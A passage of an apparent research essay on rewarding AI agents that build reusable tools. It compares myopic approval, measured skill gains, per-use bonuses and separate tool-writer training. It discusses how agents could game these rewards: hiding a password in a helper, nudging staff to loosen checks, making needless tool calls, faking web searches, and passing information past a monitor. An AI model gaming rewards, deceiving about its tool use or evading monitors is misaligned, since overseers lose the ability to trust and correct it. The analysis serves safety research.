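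An overseer in the ledger example could make the same mistake by running a frozen copy of the agent on the next five tasks and rewarding whatever tokens it saved. The reward would include savings from a hidden password as well as those from the helper.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. The safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the job themselves. The second is for overseers to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second method to be the right choice in many cases. The third is to ask a more powerful predictor. The fourth is to have the overseer finish the job in a simulator, and the fifth is to have the agent do so. The least safe is to observe the real outcome, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

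The team seems to have become stricter about prediction markets. The original post lists them as an acceptable source of approval. In the paper, they warn that traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the hack without understanding it. The follow-up, *MONA Three Month Later*, rules out highly accurate simulators of the future, such as prediction markets, because they would restore the incentive for multi-step hacks.

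It seems safer to forecast demand for a tool than its results. The number of statements a supplier will send depends mostly on the supplier, and the company can estimate it from its own records. But the number of tokens the agent will save next month depends on everything the agent does, including actions nobody would approve.

Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMaster*, come close to an end-of-task payment, but they measure a skill's effect instead of asking an overseer to predict it. After each task, the agent can add a skill, revise one or leave the library alone. The software then runs four related tasks with the old library and again with the new one. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores 1 plus the fraction of allowed steps it didn't use. Leaving out a small term for correct formatting, the payment is

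average gain in score + 0.3 × (tasks that improved − tasks that got worse) / 4

For example, suppose a run may take up to 50 steps. A new skill turns one failed run into a run that succeeds in 30 steps, which adds 1.4. It also shortens another run from 20 steps to 10, which adds 0.2, and changes nothing on the other two tasks. The average gain over the four tasks is 0.4, and the second term adds 0.15, so the agent earns 0.55.

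During training, the software keeps an edit only if this reward is positive, so a useless skill gets no reward. The share of reviews in which the agent changed the library fell from about 19% to 2%. The agent succeeded on 98.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 89.9% for SkillRL. Removing the reward clearly lowered its success. The extra runs made training take 32% longer.

The four test tasks measure how much a skill helps on one related task, but not how many such tasks the agent will face. The reward doesn't subtract the tokens used to write the skill. It is near the unsafe end of Farquhar and colleagues' ranking because the agent itself finishes the simulated work. If the test tasks included a password worth keeping, a skill that saved it could earn a reward.

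In SkillOS, Ouyang and colleagues came closer to a real forecast by having the model Qwen3-32B score whether each edit was likely to help with future tasks. They gave this score a tenth of the weight of actual success. Without the score, success on ALFWorld fell by 2.6 points, but the drop may be noise because the full system's results varied by about 4.6 points between runs. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test the score as a replacement for later results.

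A formula could also replace the overseer. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) proposes rewarding agents whose successful attempts can be described compactly as combinations of repeated skills. This reward needs no credit from later tasks, but it assumes that patterns in current successes will be useful again. In the ledger example, the formula couldn't distinguish a supplier that is about to leave from one that will write every week.

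### Paying when someone uses the tool

Developers can avoid forecasting how often the helper will be used by assigning the reward after each use. Whenever a later task uses the helper, they could add 1,500 tokens' worth of reward to the task in which the agent wrote it. An unused helper would add no reward.

This bonus effectively lengthens the episode, because the first task's reward depends on what happens in later tasks. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode extends to the last use that earns a bonus. For the general helper to be worth writing in the first task, the reward must count 12 more uses, which takes four more tasks. An ordinary long episode would also have to span five tasks, and would recover the same 62,000 tokens.

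The bonus brings back fewer incentives than a full five-task episode would, because it counts later rewards only when the agent uses a saved tool. Loosening the checks would earn no bonus, but saving a login function with a hidden password would. The agent could also gain by making later tasks depend on its tool, for example by storing the ledger entries in a format that only that tool can read.

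How the agent might game the bonus depends on which task receives it. If only the first task does, training rewards writing instructions that tell the agent to call the helper more often than necessary, but it doesn't reward unnecessary calls in the second task. SAGE gives the bonus to both tasks, so a single unnecessary call in the second can earn the full bonus if the agent completes both. Wang and colleagues found no sign that this filled the library with useless functions. The trained agent wrote fewer functions than the untrained model and used more of them, though the researchers didn't check whether each use was necessary.

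More evidence about needless use comes from agents that call tools supplied by their developers, such as search engines and calculators. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a reward for chemistry questions that gave credit for the right calls without penalizing extra ones. The agent made 18.33 calls per question when it needed 3.15, and about half were repeats. In 97% of episodes, it used up its calls without answering. Adding a penalty for unneeded calls brought the number to within 0.1 of what was needed.

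OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviors OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. According to a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, apparently from OpenAI's own research, a training bug caused this by rewarding superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior when it was deployed, according to the passage.

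Many developers give a bonus for tool use only when the final answer is right. *OpenReward* (2025) reports that removing this condition led to too much searching, while rewarding only the final answer led to too little. *LexiHorizon* (2026) uses the same condition and stops increasing the bonus after 30 calls. But a correct answer doesn't show that the tool was needed. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a conditional bonus for successful tool use raised the share of attempts with at least one call from about 20% to 100%.

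*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a small model to judge whether each tool call was necessary. The agent loses reward for unnecessary calls but gains none for necessary ones. Applied to saved tools, this would discourage pointless calls but give the agent no reason to write a tool.

Penalties for tool calls can also go wrong. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a reward that gave a perfect tool score to attempts with no calls, and the model stopped using tools altogether. The developers fixed this by giving the full score for one call and lowering it with each additional call.

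Rewarding an agent for creating a tool is the easiest scheme to exploit. *SEARL* (2026) rewards an agent whenever it creates a new tool in the required format, and separately when a call runs successfully. Neither reward requires the tool to help in a later task, so the ledger agent could get more reward by writing ten small helpers than by writing one good one.

### A long horizon for the tool writer only

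Developers can also train one part of the system on results from many tasks and leave the rest on a per-task objective. SkillOS does this by training a separate curator while keeping the model that does the tasks frozen. This removes the need to forecast reuse, because the later tasks provide evidence of it.

In the ledger example, a separate tool writer that acts between tasks would leave the first task of each kind to be done by hand. The supplier helper would then be worthwhile only for groups of at least three tasks, and the general helper only for groups of at least six. The twenty tasks would take 66,700 tokens, saving 53,300 of the possible 62,000. The other 8,700 would be lost because each tool becomes available one task late.

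The tool writer still has long-horizon incentives. It would benefit from putting a password into a skill, or from adding instructions that persuade staff to loosen the checks. But the part of the agent that talks to staff and handles passwords isn't trained with those incentives, and the writer can influence later tasks only through files that someone can inspect. This is an advantage over giving the whole agent a five-task episode.

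The loan experiment is a reason not to rely too much on that inspection. In that experiment, one model wrote text for a frozen model to read and learned to pass on information that a monitor missed. A curator could likewise learn wording that makes the frozen model skip a check without an explicit instruction in the file. Nobody has reported this in SkillOS, but its published tests measured success and efficiency, not this kind of influence.

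In SkillOS, Ouyang and colleagues also add a small reward for keeping the library short, to discourage the curator from copying in whole task records instead of working out what is useful in them. Without this reward, success fell by 1.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

The separation is weaker when one model both solves tasks and writes skills. In SkillRise, Lu and colleagues give task-solving steps credit for the current task and skill-writing steps credit for later tasks, but they train the same parameters for both. SkillMaster also uses one model, with separate advantages for solving and writing. A habit learned while writing skills, such as saving anything that might be useful later, could therefore appear while the agent is solving a task. The credit formulas can't prevent that, and neither group tested for it.

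A method can freeze the model that does the tasks and still not train across tasks. *Skill-R1* (2026) also keeps skills outside a frozen model, but it improves each skill over repeated attempts at the same problem. This training doesn't directly reward the skill writer for writing skills that help with different tasks.

### What a forecast can miss

The case for short episodes with rewards based on forecast reuse is strongest when the work is regular, as when a company knows which suppliers send statements every month. The forecast also only has to predict correctly whether reuse will exceed the break-even count, which may be as low as two or three uses for long mechanical jobs, judging by Ni and colleagues' results. Rewarding tool-making this way would lose little, and it would avoid rewarding the agent for whatever a hidden password saves later.

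The opposite view is that overseers can't tell which tools will matter. In SEAR, agents used a few skills far more than the rest. One of these was a routine for pinching a bowl by its rim, and an overseer probably couldn't have predicted how often later programs would import it.

SkillOS offers some indirect support for this view. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 50.7% of ALFWorld tasks when Gemini 2.5 Pro managed the library using its own judgment, and on 61.2% when a much smaller curator trained on later results managed it. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model wrote skills that didn't suit the weaker one. When Gemini did the tasks, it succeeded on 79.3% with its own curation and 80.2% with the trained curator. A forecaster may therefore need to know which agent will use the tool as well as what work is coming.

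Poor forecasts can also make an agent useless without making it dangerous. This may have happened in the camera game when Heath replaced perfect approval with the difference between two trained predictors, one for intended behavior and one for hacking, though the short training may also be a cause.

The bowl routine is weaker evidence against short episodes than it first appears, because the agent needed it for the task it was doing. A per-task objective can reward writing such a tool without forecasting its reuse, provided something saves the tool afterwards. Rewarding tools for their forecast reuse would lose the most on tools that take a lot of effort to make and whose later uses are hard to predict. A general helper for suppliers the company hasn't met yet could be one of these.

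Researchers could measure this loss by asking overseers to forecast the uses of each new tool in a library like SEAR's, running the later tasks, and counting how many tokens the agent would have wasted or failed to save by following the forecasts. None of these studies does this. Until someone does, a cautious developer could use rewards based on such forecasts for regular work and reserve longer episodes for a separate tool writer whose files people check.
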